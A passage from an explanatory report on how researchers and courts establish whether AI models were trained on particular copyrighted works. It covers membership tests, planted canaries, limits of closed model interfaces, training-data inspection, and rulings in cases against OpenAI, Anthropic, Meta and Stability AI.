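Next, the group tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence that the models had been trained on the benchmark files. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, which the group considers borderline because they ran about 30 such tests. A negative result doesn't rule out training on a file, because the test misses files that appear only once in the training data, and a developer may have shuffled the questions before training.

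The test can give false positives when a benchmark's questions are not in random order. In MMLU, it flagged 14 of the 57 files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on medical literature. Neither model can have trained on those files. A model may assign a higher probability to the published order if similar questions are side by side or the questions are numbered, even if it has never trained on them. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions and say publicly that they did.

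*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to open models with about 7 billion weights. At a significance level of 0.001, it reported signs of training on multilingual benchmarks for every model except the base version of Google's Gemma. These results are proof only if the order of each file was random.

### Keeping the mark and proving the draw

These methods cover only material that the owner has not yet published, except for files that happened to be in random order. An author can't add a canary to copies of an old novel that developers have already collected.

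Developers also remove duplicates from their data before training. The most common method, according to Meeus and colleagues, removes only duplicates of whole documents, so a trap repeated across otherwise different articles remains. Removing repeated passages would delete all but one copy of the trap, but it takes much more computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore uses "fuzzy" traps, slightly different versions of the same sequence, which a search for exact repetitions would miss.

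Another kind of mark, also tested by Wei, Wang and Jia, replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. A developer can reverse this by converting the characters back. The substitution also makes a text harder for models to use. Huang and colleagues found that it changed models' accuracy on MMLU by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for their own word-pair edits. Their word pairs could still be detected after 20 to 30 percent of the words were randomly deleted, with average p-values below 0.01 on all three benchmarks. But they don't claim that the marks would withstand a developer who deliberately rewrites the data, and they cite earlier work showing that no strong watermark can survive every rewriting.

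In court, the random draw of the marks may be the easiest point to attack. An owner could test 1,000 codes on a finished model, pick the one with the lowest loss and insert it into an old web page. That code would rank first even if the developer had never used the page. With secret word pairs, an owner could look at the model's answers and then claim to have chosen in advance the pairs that appear together most often. An owner could also choose an easy code before publication, such as 123-456-789, which almost any model would give a low loss.

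The owner therefore needs a record that someone else can check. Before publication, a notary could draw the code from a stated list, keep a sealed copy and save a dated copy of the marked article. The record should state which score and cutoff the owner will use. The owner also has to disclose the tests that found nothing. If the owner tests 20 models that were not trained on the article, each at a 1 percent false positive rate, and the results are independent, there is up to an 18 percent chance that at least one will be wrongly flagged.

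## What does a closed interface hide, and what would more access settle?

A planted mark or any other trace of training is useful only if the auditor can test the model for it. But customers reach a closed model only through other software, which limits what they can request, may add material to the request, and may block or replace the answer.

### What the restrictions do to each test

Restricted access has most affected tests that use log-probabilities. These include the loss and Min-K% scores, most forms of dataset inference, the ranking of canaries and the test of a benchmark's published order. OpenAI withholds log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic leaves the field for them empty in its OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirmed that Google's 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.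 An auditor can still get them for some of OpenAI's cheaper models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, with reasoning switched off. But OpenAI may have trained Terra and Astra on different data, so results for Terra may not apply to Astra.

Access can also change during an audit. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that requests were failing that had worked until a few days earlier. Another customer found that errors occurred only when requesting two or more alternatives per token. The error message gave no reason.

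Repeating a question many times is the main substitute for log-probabilities, but hidden reasoning can undermine it. Claude Fable 5 doesn't necessarily reason before every answer, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, customers can't switch the reasoning off and never get it in raw form. Suppose an auditor asks for the next word of a passage and gets "spoons" in four of ten answers. If each answer followed different hidden reasoning, 0.4 doesn't estimate the probability of "spoons" directly after the passage. Anthropic also mentions a text watermark in the output of some models. If the watermark makes certain tokens more likely after certain words, it could skew every repeated answer towards the same tokens, which would distort the estimate further.

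The text-only test by Lau and colleagues depends on prefill, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 reject any request that uses prefill. Without it, tests that check single tokens get almost no usable answers. Multiple-choice quizzes are less affected because they only need the model to answer a question.

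Output filters mainly weaken extraction, since they can stop a recitation partway through. On Anthropic's products, a blocked request may also go to a different model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic names Opus 5 as the current fallback for biology and chemistry requests, so an auditor testing whether Fable 5.1 was trained on a chemistry textbook could measure Opus 5 instead. Anthropic also blocks attempts to train other models on Fable's answers and describes its safeguards as intentionally broad. A test that sends 237,000 nearly identical requests might look like such an attempt.

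Chat products usually include company instructions that customers can't see. If these instructions tell the model not to quote long passages from books, its refusal to recite a novel is no evidence about its training data.

Web search causes the opposite error. A chatbot that can search may find a newspaper article online and quote it perfectly, even if the developer never trained the model on it. The auditor should switch search off, and can check that it is off by asking for an article published that morning. If the chatbot recites the article, the text came from a live search.

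Finally, the model behind a name can change. OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, and could point the name at another model later. An auditor can make a test easier to repeat by requesting a dated version, but companies retire those too. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the November 13, 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, less than 17 months after its date. A lawsuit can easily last longer, and after the shutdown the defendant's expert could not repeat the plaintiff's test through the public interface.

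Removing all these restrictions would not make membership tests reliable. Hayes and colleagues could see every probability and train their own reference models, but their AUCs for models trained in the usual way were still below 0.70. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that membership signals weaken when the developer has reworded the training text.

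### The argument for access from inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a model's answers. One reason is that an outsider can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. Another is that a developer who knows the test can adjust the product to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. They want auditors to have the weights and what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documents and internal test results. They write that auditors may need the training data itself to check whether a developer's use of data complied with copyright law.

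*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least querying the model, because the answers are direct evidence about the system being audited. Documents about the model could be wrong or describe a different version. The two papers are compatible because this one leaves open when an auditor needs stronger access.

Access to the training data would settle more than access to the weights. An auditor with the weights could show that a model has memorized passages of a novel that it would almost never recite in practice. But most works leave too faint a trace in the weights for any test to find. A search of the training data can find a work even if the developer used it only once.

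An outsider could benefit from inside access in at least four ways:

| Form of access | What a positive result shows | Main cost | Whom the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection under a court order | The work is in the files that the developer handed over | A lawsuit and technical experts | The developer, to hand over every file |
| Search by a third party | The work is in the data that the third party received | Building and storing an index | The third party, and the developer to supply all the data |
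| Attribution queries run by the developer | The developer's estimate of a work's influence | Computation comparable to training the model | The developer, for the data and the scores |
| Cryptographic commitment | The recorded dataset produced the model, apart from small additions | Keeping records from the start of training, and retraining parts of the model | Whoever checks the records, or whoever certified the dataset |

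### Searching the training data

AI2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and users can compare a model's answers with all of it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the search tool that does this. For the 32-billion-weight model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because AI2 sorted the data beforehand. In effect, it listed the text that starts at every position in the data and put the list in alphabetical order. A search can then halve the list at every step, so it needs only about 42 steps to look up a phrase among 4.6 trillion entries. If the phrase isn't in the list, one of the two entries next to where it would be shares the longest possible opening with it. A single lookup at each position in the model's answer therefore finds the longest match that starts there.

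Most of these matches are short or commonplace. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches and displays at most ten documents for each. In the group's tests, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

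An OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Someone testing a closed model could not have run that search, and might have taken the phrase as a sign that the developer had used Tolkien's own books. An author can also search the index for sentences from her own book, without prompting the model, to learn whether they are in the data. If they came from a web page, she can often see its address.

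Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the model's answer. OLMoTrace also finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point scale for ranking the true source first. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many other documents shared. Someone searching for a book in reworded training data would have the same problem, and would need the developer's original files or the code that changed them.

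A plaintiff suing a closed developer can ask a court to order an inspection, in which experts search the training data under confidentiality rules. If they find the disputed book, that largely settles the statistical dispute over whether it was in the data. If they don't, the result is less conclusive, because the developer may have deleted an early dataset or failed to hand over one of several collections, although the threat of penalties discourages deliberate concealment. The documents that come with the data can matter as much as the data. Ertan and colleagues point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

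Inspection helps only those who can afford a lawsuit and get far enough in it. A third party with a permanent index of the training data could answer the same question for any author. The hardware AI2 uses suggests this would cost very little compared with training a large model. Liu and colleagues note that their tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data.

Developers worry that outside auditors could leak their data or weights. Casper and colleagues describe several precautions. Auditors could write and test their searches on mock data for the developer to run on the real data, or they could work in a secure room at the company, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both used in financial auditing, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues suggest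 that auditors may be less of a risk than a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

### Why developers don't offer attribution

A developer has the weights, the training data and the gradients, so it could run attribution queries for outsiders. An author would submit a short story written by the chatbot and get back the training items with the highest influence scores. If her novel were on the list, the developer would have confirmed that it was in the training data. If it weren't, the developer might still have trained on the novel, but its effect on that story could have been too small to make the list.

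The service would also need a lot of computation and storage. For a large language model, even the most efficient influence-function methods of 2024 would have needed about as much computation to set up as training the model did, and much more storage than the model. Their accuracy on the largest models was unknown.

Developers could use attribution internally to find the training items behind a false or biased answer and to choose better data for the next model. Offering it to the public is less attractive because the selection of training data is a trade secret that competitors could partly reconstruct from the attributions, and some of the data may be private or covered by contracts. Any attribution to a copyrighted book would also give the book's author evidence for a lawsuit.

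A developer could reduce these risks by answering queries only about certain parts of the data, or by naming the source of an item without showing its text. But the developer would then choose which sources outsiders could learn about, and one that had used pirated books could leave them out. Outsiders also couldn't check the scores.

### Tying a model to a recorded dataset

Cryptography can make it harder for a developer to change its account of the data later. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer hash the training data and the records of the training run, combine the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and sign it. An inspector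 who later received part of the records could check that they matched what the developer had signed.

The signature shows only that the records haven't changed since the developer signed them. To connect the records to the model, the 2020 proposal has the inspector repeat the training, and it assumes that this gives exactly the same weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that small hardware variations prevent an exact match in practice and that repeating a whole training run costs far too much anyway, so it proposes cheaper checks.

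In one proposed scheme, the developer gives the inspector the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector picks a few segments of the run, retrains each from the preceding checkpoint on the data the developer claims to have used, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the claim is true, the two should match closely but not exactly.

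A faster test covers the segments that the inspector doesn't retrain. It uses the following quantity:

memorization of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on the text

Suppose the average loss on held-out texts stays at 3.20 throughout training. Before the model trains on a segment, the loss on that segment's texts is also about 3.20, so their memorization, the difference between the two losses, is about zero. Right after training on the segment, the loss might be 3.12, for a memorization of 0.08, which then shrinks to 0.03 as training continues. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, memorization peaked, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the texts. If the peak is missing, the checkpoint probably didn't come from training on the claimed data. Checking 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training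 run.

The scheme also stops the developer from inventing a suitable dataset afterwards. The developer must shuffle the data into an order calculated from the hashes of all the texts. Replacing a single text would change the whole order, so it would no longer match the checkpoints.

The scheme can't reliably catch a small amount of extra data that the developer leaves out of the records. The memorization test doesn't help because the inspector doesn't know which texts to test. When Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5 percent of one segment of a GPT-2 run, retraining that segment revealed it. But each segment had about 490 million tokens, so 5 percent is the length of about 190 novels, and one novel would be less than 0.03 percent. The inspector also has to pick the right segment. If a run has 100 segments and the developer has hidden data in two of them, an inspector who retrains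 five at random has about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one of the two. Choi and colleagues conclude that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

The developer also has to set the scheme up before training, so it can't help with existing models. The inspector needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and must see the developer's data, weights and code. The protection against invented datasets doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, because the data don't exist in advance. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that a public data trust verify training from checkpoints in a similar way, but says developers may be reluctant to reveal the checkpoints for commercial reasons.

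With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove a statement about its model's training without disclosing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses one to show that a model was trained on an authorized dataset while keeping the data and the weights secret. To save computation, it doesn't prove every step of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such proofs for fine-tuning.

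These methods suit a hospital that wants to know whether a medical model was trained on approved records. A novelist usually needs to know whether the developer also used other material, and a proof about the approved dataset doesn't rule out its use. Developers have had little reason to offer even the easier proof. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory already make verifiable statements about their data, but typically published general claims that nobody could check.

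## How have courts treated evidence from a model's behaviour?

To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so courts let them prove it indirectly, usually by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. Courts in New York and elsewhere do not require separate evidence of access if the similarity is so striking that independent creation is practically impossible.

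This rule suits recitation, since a model can't have produced 500 consecutive words of a novel independently. Copying from a copy also counts, so the novelist doesn't have to show whether the developer took the text from an e-book or a fan site, unless her claim is about piracy. The rule doesn't suit membership inference, because a low loss or a high quiz score isn't a similarity between two works. A plaintiff would have to present such a result as statistics, through an expert.

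A plaintiff needs stronger evidence as a case proceeds. Before suing, a lawyer has to make a reasonable inquiry, but federal rules allow claims that further investigation is likely to support. A few recited paragraphs or a quiz result can be enough to justify suing. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. If the case isn't dismissed, it moves on to disclosure (called discovery in the US), in which each side can demand the other's documents and data. The plaintiff doesn't need admissible evidence that the copying more likely than not happened until summary judgment or trial.

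### Outputs in the complaint

In 2023, the novelist Paul Tremblay, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI in California. They attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint and argued that it could write them only because OpenAI had trained it on the books. But a model can learn a plot from other people's writing about it, as Zhang, Das and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI makes the same point in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against a different group of authors. It argues that a model trained on thousands of reviews, blog posts and short excerpts of Tolkien may link the name Frodo Baggins with a hobbit who carries a magic ring.

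The California court didn't have to decide whether the summaries made the training claim plausible, because OpenAI didn't challenge that claim in its motion to dismiss. The judge dismissed a broader claim that all of a model's output is an infringing adaptation of the books it was trained on.

In April 2025, a judicial panel sent a dozen cases against OpenAI and Microsoft to Judge Sidney Stein in New York. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), authors in that litigation allege that ChatGPT's summaries and outlines for sequels are themselves infringing, and Stein declined to dismiss the claim. The claim depends on whether a summary takes too much of a novel's plot and characters, so it could succeed even if the model had learned the plot from Wikipedia. Stein had already ruled that a summary of a news article doesn't infringe if it shares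 only facts with the original.

The New York Times had stronger evidence. Its December 2023 complaint included an exhibit of 100 examples in which GPT-4 continued Times articles nearly word for word. In April 2025, Judge Stein allowed most of the case to proceed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his reasoning that the many examples, together with widely publicized cases, made it plausible that users were infringing copyright with OpenAI's products. The examples therefore supported a claim about infringement by users. OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss the main claim about training, except for conduct more than three years old.

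OpenAI and the Times also disputed how the newspaper had produced the examples. OpenAI complained in 2024 that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts. In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Failed attempts do little to weaken long word-for-word passages as evidence, but they could discredit a membership test.

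In August 2024, a judge in the Tremblay case ruled that the authors' lawyers could withhold their unsuccessful prompts as part of their preparation for the case. A party that presents its tests through an expert at trial must disclose the data the expert considered, which makes failed tests harder to hide.

The record labels' June 2024 lawsuits against Suno and its competitor Udio used outputs only as evidence of training. The labels described well-known songs in prompts, including Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", and printed the resulting melodies beside the originals. They didn't claim that the generated songs infringed their rights. US law lets anyone imitate a sound recording as long as they don't copy the recorded sounds.

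A matching melody is weak evidence that a company used a particular recording, because a model could learn the same melody from a cover version. The labels got stronger evidence in August 2024, when Suno told the court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025). Suno added that it had respected paywalls and passwords, and argued that the training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The statement doesn't name any recordings, but it makes it very likely that Suno used any given recording that was widely available. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month, so those claims ended without a ruling on the matching melodies as evidence.

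### From outputs to files

At the disclosure stage, plaintiffs can ask directly whether a model was trained on their work. In February 2024, the authors suing OpenAI in New York asked the company to admit or deny that each of their works was in the training data. The New York Times asked for a list of everything in the training datasets. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) describes what followed, but gives only the publishers' side.

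At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. They offered an inspection in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers say an OpenAI witness revealed in April 2026 that the company could search its data and had already searched for their content. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of ChatGPT conversations that the publishers could have searched for copied articles. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of conversations it handed over, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work. Their motion was still pending in September 2026.

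The court has also ordered OpenAI to disclose records of ChatGPT's behaviour. In January 2026, a judge confirmed that OpenAI had to produce 20 million anonymized conversations (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). In March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against recitation (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). These older logs can show what ChatGPT wrote without the filter, which an outsider can't find out by testing it today.

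The authors' case that OpenAI used their books relies on files and records. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which covers 194 works, describes how OpenAI employees downloaded books from LibGen in 2018 and later. OpenAI turned the downloads into two datasets, LibGen1 and LibGen2, which it renamed "Books1" and "Books2" in its GPT-3 paper. It deleted the files in 2022, which the authors attribute to legal concerns. The authors' evidence includes records that OpenAI created during the deletion.

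OpenAI's September 2026 brief confirms that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from LibGen, but says it didn't train any of the other models in the case on them. If that is right, LibGen downloads can't explain why GPT-4o recognized paywalled O'Reilly books in the quiz by Rosenblat and colleagues. OpenAI says it trained the later models on other public websites, and that those sites contain some or all of the authors' books, or parts of them.

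OpenAI also makes a limited concession by not disputing, "for the purposes of this motion only", that it used one or more of the authors' 212 works. It wants a ruling that training on books is fair use, and if it gets one, nobody will need to work out which books it used. If it doesn't, the concession lapses and the authors may have to prove that it used each book.

### Matching articles against the training data

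The news publishers have to do this for millions of articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes how they compared their archives with the training data. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles that pass two tests. At least 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy found in the data, and the two texts must share at least 16 consecutive words. The experts remove quoted material first, so that articles don't match just because they quote the same speech.

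Suppose an article has 500 words, and therefore 498 three-word sequences. If the copy differs in every twentieth word, it keeps 425 of the sequences, or 85 percent, and has runs of 19 matching words, so the article passes. If every fifteenth word differs, the copy keeps 399 sequences, just over 80 percent, but the article fails because the longest run is only 14 words. The publishers leave articles below the thresholds for a jury.

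This tests membership without inferring anything from the model's behaviour. It could wrongly count a wire story that many newspapers printed as a copy of the Times's own version, and it could miss an article that the developer had heavily cleaned or shortened. An opposing expert can find such mistakes by reading the two texts side by side, which isn't possible with a loss value.

The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles. OpenAI says the publishers' experts contend that it trained on 6.3 million of them, and it argues that there is no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million. The difference could greatly affect the damages, because US law sets statutory damages per infringed work, normally at $750 or more. The parties also disagree about whether each article counts as a work or only each newspaper issue does.

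Both sides ran large tests of what the models reproduce. OpenAI summarizes them in its brief against the authors and in a parallel *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) against the publishers:

| Test | Run by | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real chats for book text | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 14 matches, the longest 122 words |
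| Search of real chats for book text | Authors | 108 million conversations | 31 matches |
| Search of real chats for article text | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 matches |
| Prompts about 710 articles | OpenAI's expert | 68,000 outputs | No matches |
| Prompts designed to extract 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | 9,400 prompts | 2.3 percent of the text on average |
| Prompts containing book passages | Authors' expert | 5.3 million prompts | Longest match 1,899 words |
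| Prompts designed to extract articles | Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles |

The searches of real chats measure what Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call regurgitation, in which a model reproduces a text whether or not the user wanted it. The tests with special prompts measure extraction. OpenAI uses both kinds of evidence to argue that its training was fair use, on the grounds that a chatbot can't replace books it almost never shows to users.

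The same results are much stronger as evidence of training. The 1,899 words came from *A Game of Thrones*, and no model could produce such a passage by chance. The match is therefore close to conclusive proof that OpenAI trained on at least that part of the book, even though, as OpenAI points out, the words are only 0.62 percent of the novel. Ahmed and colleagues had extracted none of the novel when they tested GPT-4.1 from outside.

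The last row of the table also shows how little of the training data extraction can find. Even if the 2.6 percent rate applied to all 10.8 million articles, extraction would find about 280,000, compared with the 6.3 million that the experts matched in the data itself. Extraction would therefore have missed more than 95 percent of those matches. The experts also had access to unreleased models and special settings that ordinary customers don't get.

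Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that by mid-November 2026, Stein had not ruled on the motions and had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, the law professor Matthew Sag expects Stein's ruling to be the first anywhere on fair use in training that addresses news publishers' claims.

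### When nobody disputes the training

In the best-known cases decided so far, developers did not seriously dispute that they had used the works. *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) rested on documents and admissions, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given its users infringing copies. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. To qualify for a share, a book had to be in the pirated collections that Anthropic had downloaded and meet conditions such as timely copyright registration. The parties drew up a list of about 480,000 books from the files. An author would have received nothing from the settlement for a book that Claude could recite but that was not in those files.

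Silverman and 12 other authors sued Meta over its Llama models in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which was decided two days after *Bartz*. Meta did not dispute that it had copied their books for training, and internal documents showed that it had used pirated libraries. Experts could not get Llama to recite more than about 50 words from any of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria treated this as evidence that Llama did not replace the books and ruled for Meta on fair use, but he stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. If Meta had denied using the books and the authors had only Llama's recitations as evidence, their case would have been weak even though Meta had used the books.

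In its case against Stability AI, the photo agency Getty Images had evidence that some pictures generated by the company's Stable Diffusion model contained distorted versions of Getty's watermark. A model is very unlikely to invent that mark, so it works much like a planted canary, although Getty added it to deter copying, not to test models. Its appearance shows that the developer trained on some pictures with the watermark, but not which ones.

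Stability admitted before the trial in London that its training data included some Getty images, so their use was not in dispute. But British copyright law covers only copying in the United Kingdom, and Getty had no adequate evidence that Stability had trained the model there. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025. Tests of the model's behaviour could not have shown where it was trained, because a model behaves the same wherever its developer trains it. Getty watermarks in the model's output did support a separate trademark claim, and the High Court found limited infringement involving early versions of the model.

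The case involving Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, came closer to the traditional inference of copying. Ross had trained a search tool on legal questions and answers that a contractor wrote with access to Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas compared those questions with Westlaw's summaries of court rulings, called headnotes. For 2,243 headnotes, he found the copying so obvious that he did not leave it to a jury. He had evidence of access and close similarity, but the similarity was between the headnotes and the tool's training material, not its output. An appeals court took up the case to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair, and it ruled in September 2026.

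### Could a membership test be used at trial?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have admitted or rejected membership inference as proof of training. A plaintiff who offered such a test in a US federal court would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. The plaintiff would have to show that the expert's testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

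Judges assess whether expert evidence is reliable using *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They can ask whether the method has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether there are standards for applying it, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. No single answer is decisive. Courts already use this test in AI copyright cases. Bibas (2024), in *Memorandum Opinion*, applied it to experts on both sides of the Ross case.

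Membership inference does reasonably well on the first two questions, since researchers have published many tests of it. The main difficulty is the error rate, because the defence could cite the argument by Zhang, Das and colleagues that nobody outside the company can know it. There is also no agreed standard for choosing the score, the threshold or the comparison texts, and many researchers reject the method as proof. A randomly drawn canary would be much easier to defend, because the random draw determines its false positive rate.

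Ertan and colleagues raise a different objection under *Daubert*, that a test can't be reliable evidence if the accused developer could have defeated it by rewording the training text. This seems too strict for a positive result, because rewording makes a test miss works the developer used but doesn't make it flag works the developer never used. They also assume that the judge can't see the training data, but the plaintiffs' experts in the OpenAI litigation searched it. A membership test would therefore matter most where a developer had destroyed both the data and the records.

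A judge might still let a jury hear about a disputed method. In a 2026 music case, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026), each side tried to exclude the other's experts on musical similarity. The court excluded one rebuttal report but held that most of the disagreements affected the weight of the testimony, not its admissibility. An expert on membership inference could benefit from the same approach if the dispute were about the choice of comparison texts, but an unknown error rate is a more basic problem.

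Litigants are now asking courts to rule on experts who test for memorization. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that the defendants in a California case over the Mosaic models want to exclude a witness. They say he asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and repeated its answers. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) describes a proposed class of authors defending an expert who used a language model to judge whether another model had memorized their works and styles. In the OpenAI litigation, Judge Stein struck out a supplemental expert report in October 2026, but that report concerned the effect of AI-written books on the market (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026).

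Even if a court admits a test as evidence, the test still has to persuade the court. The civil standard of proof, more likely than not, is much less demanding than the one-in-a-hundred p-values that researchers prefer, but it applies to the probability that the claim is true, not to the p-value. In the earlier example of 10,000 works, a flagged work had a 48 percent chance of having been in the training data, which would fall just short of the standard. Documents about the developer's use of the works raised that chance to 89 percent, so a plaintiff might get further by combining a test with documents than by relying on either alone.

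### When is the model itself a copy?

A court can also use a model's recitation of a work to decide whether the finished model contains a copy of it. The Munich Regional Court did so in November 2025, in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs, largely word for word, when users simply asked for them. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, but argued that the model had only learned patterns and that users were responsible for the outputs.

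The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It concluded that the model had memorized them, and that both the memorization and the display of the lyrics in the chat were reproductions under German copyright law. The reasoning is close to the American inference from striking similarity. But both sides agreed that the model had been trained on the lyrics, so the court used this reasoning to establish what was in the model. The ruling was open to appeal.

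One week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge held that it was not, because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, but later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that anyone could get by prompting the model, while Getty's argument did not depend on extracting particular photographs.

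US courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote about it in 2026. They had rejected only the broader idea that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything it trained on. At a hearing in the Kadrey case, Judge Chhabria said that for this to be true, one would have to put the Llama model next to Silverman's book and find them similar. "That makes my head explode", he said, according to *The rare bug is an existential threat*.

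The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. An MP3 file meets the definition even though nobody can read a song from its numbers, because a player turns them into the same song every time. A language model, however, may produce a given page once in three attempts or once in a billion. Lemley and Cooper argue that the statute and earlier cases give little help in deciding whether a model contains a copy, and predict that courts will look at how the model functions. On their account, a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

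By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, which it can reproduce from a few opening words, but probably not of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data but left almost no trace. Cases in between are harder, such as a passage that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, but he had no clients when the article appeared.

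Others would require plaintiffs to prove more. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) accepts that a model encodes information about its training data but denies that this makes the model legally a copy. It stresses that users start the generation process and may supply much of the text in their prompts. *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (2025), a law professor's post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, argues that plaintiffs should have to show an infringing output for each work, because the fact that models memorize some of their data does not show that they memorized a particular book.

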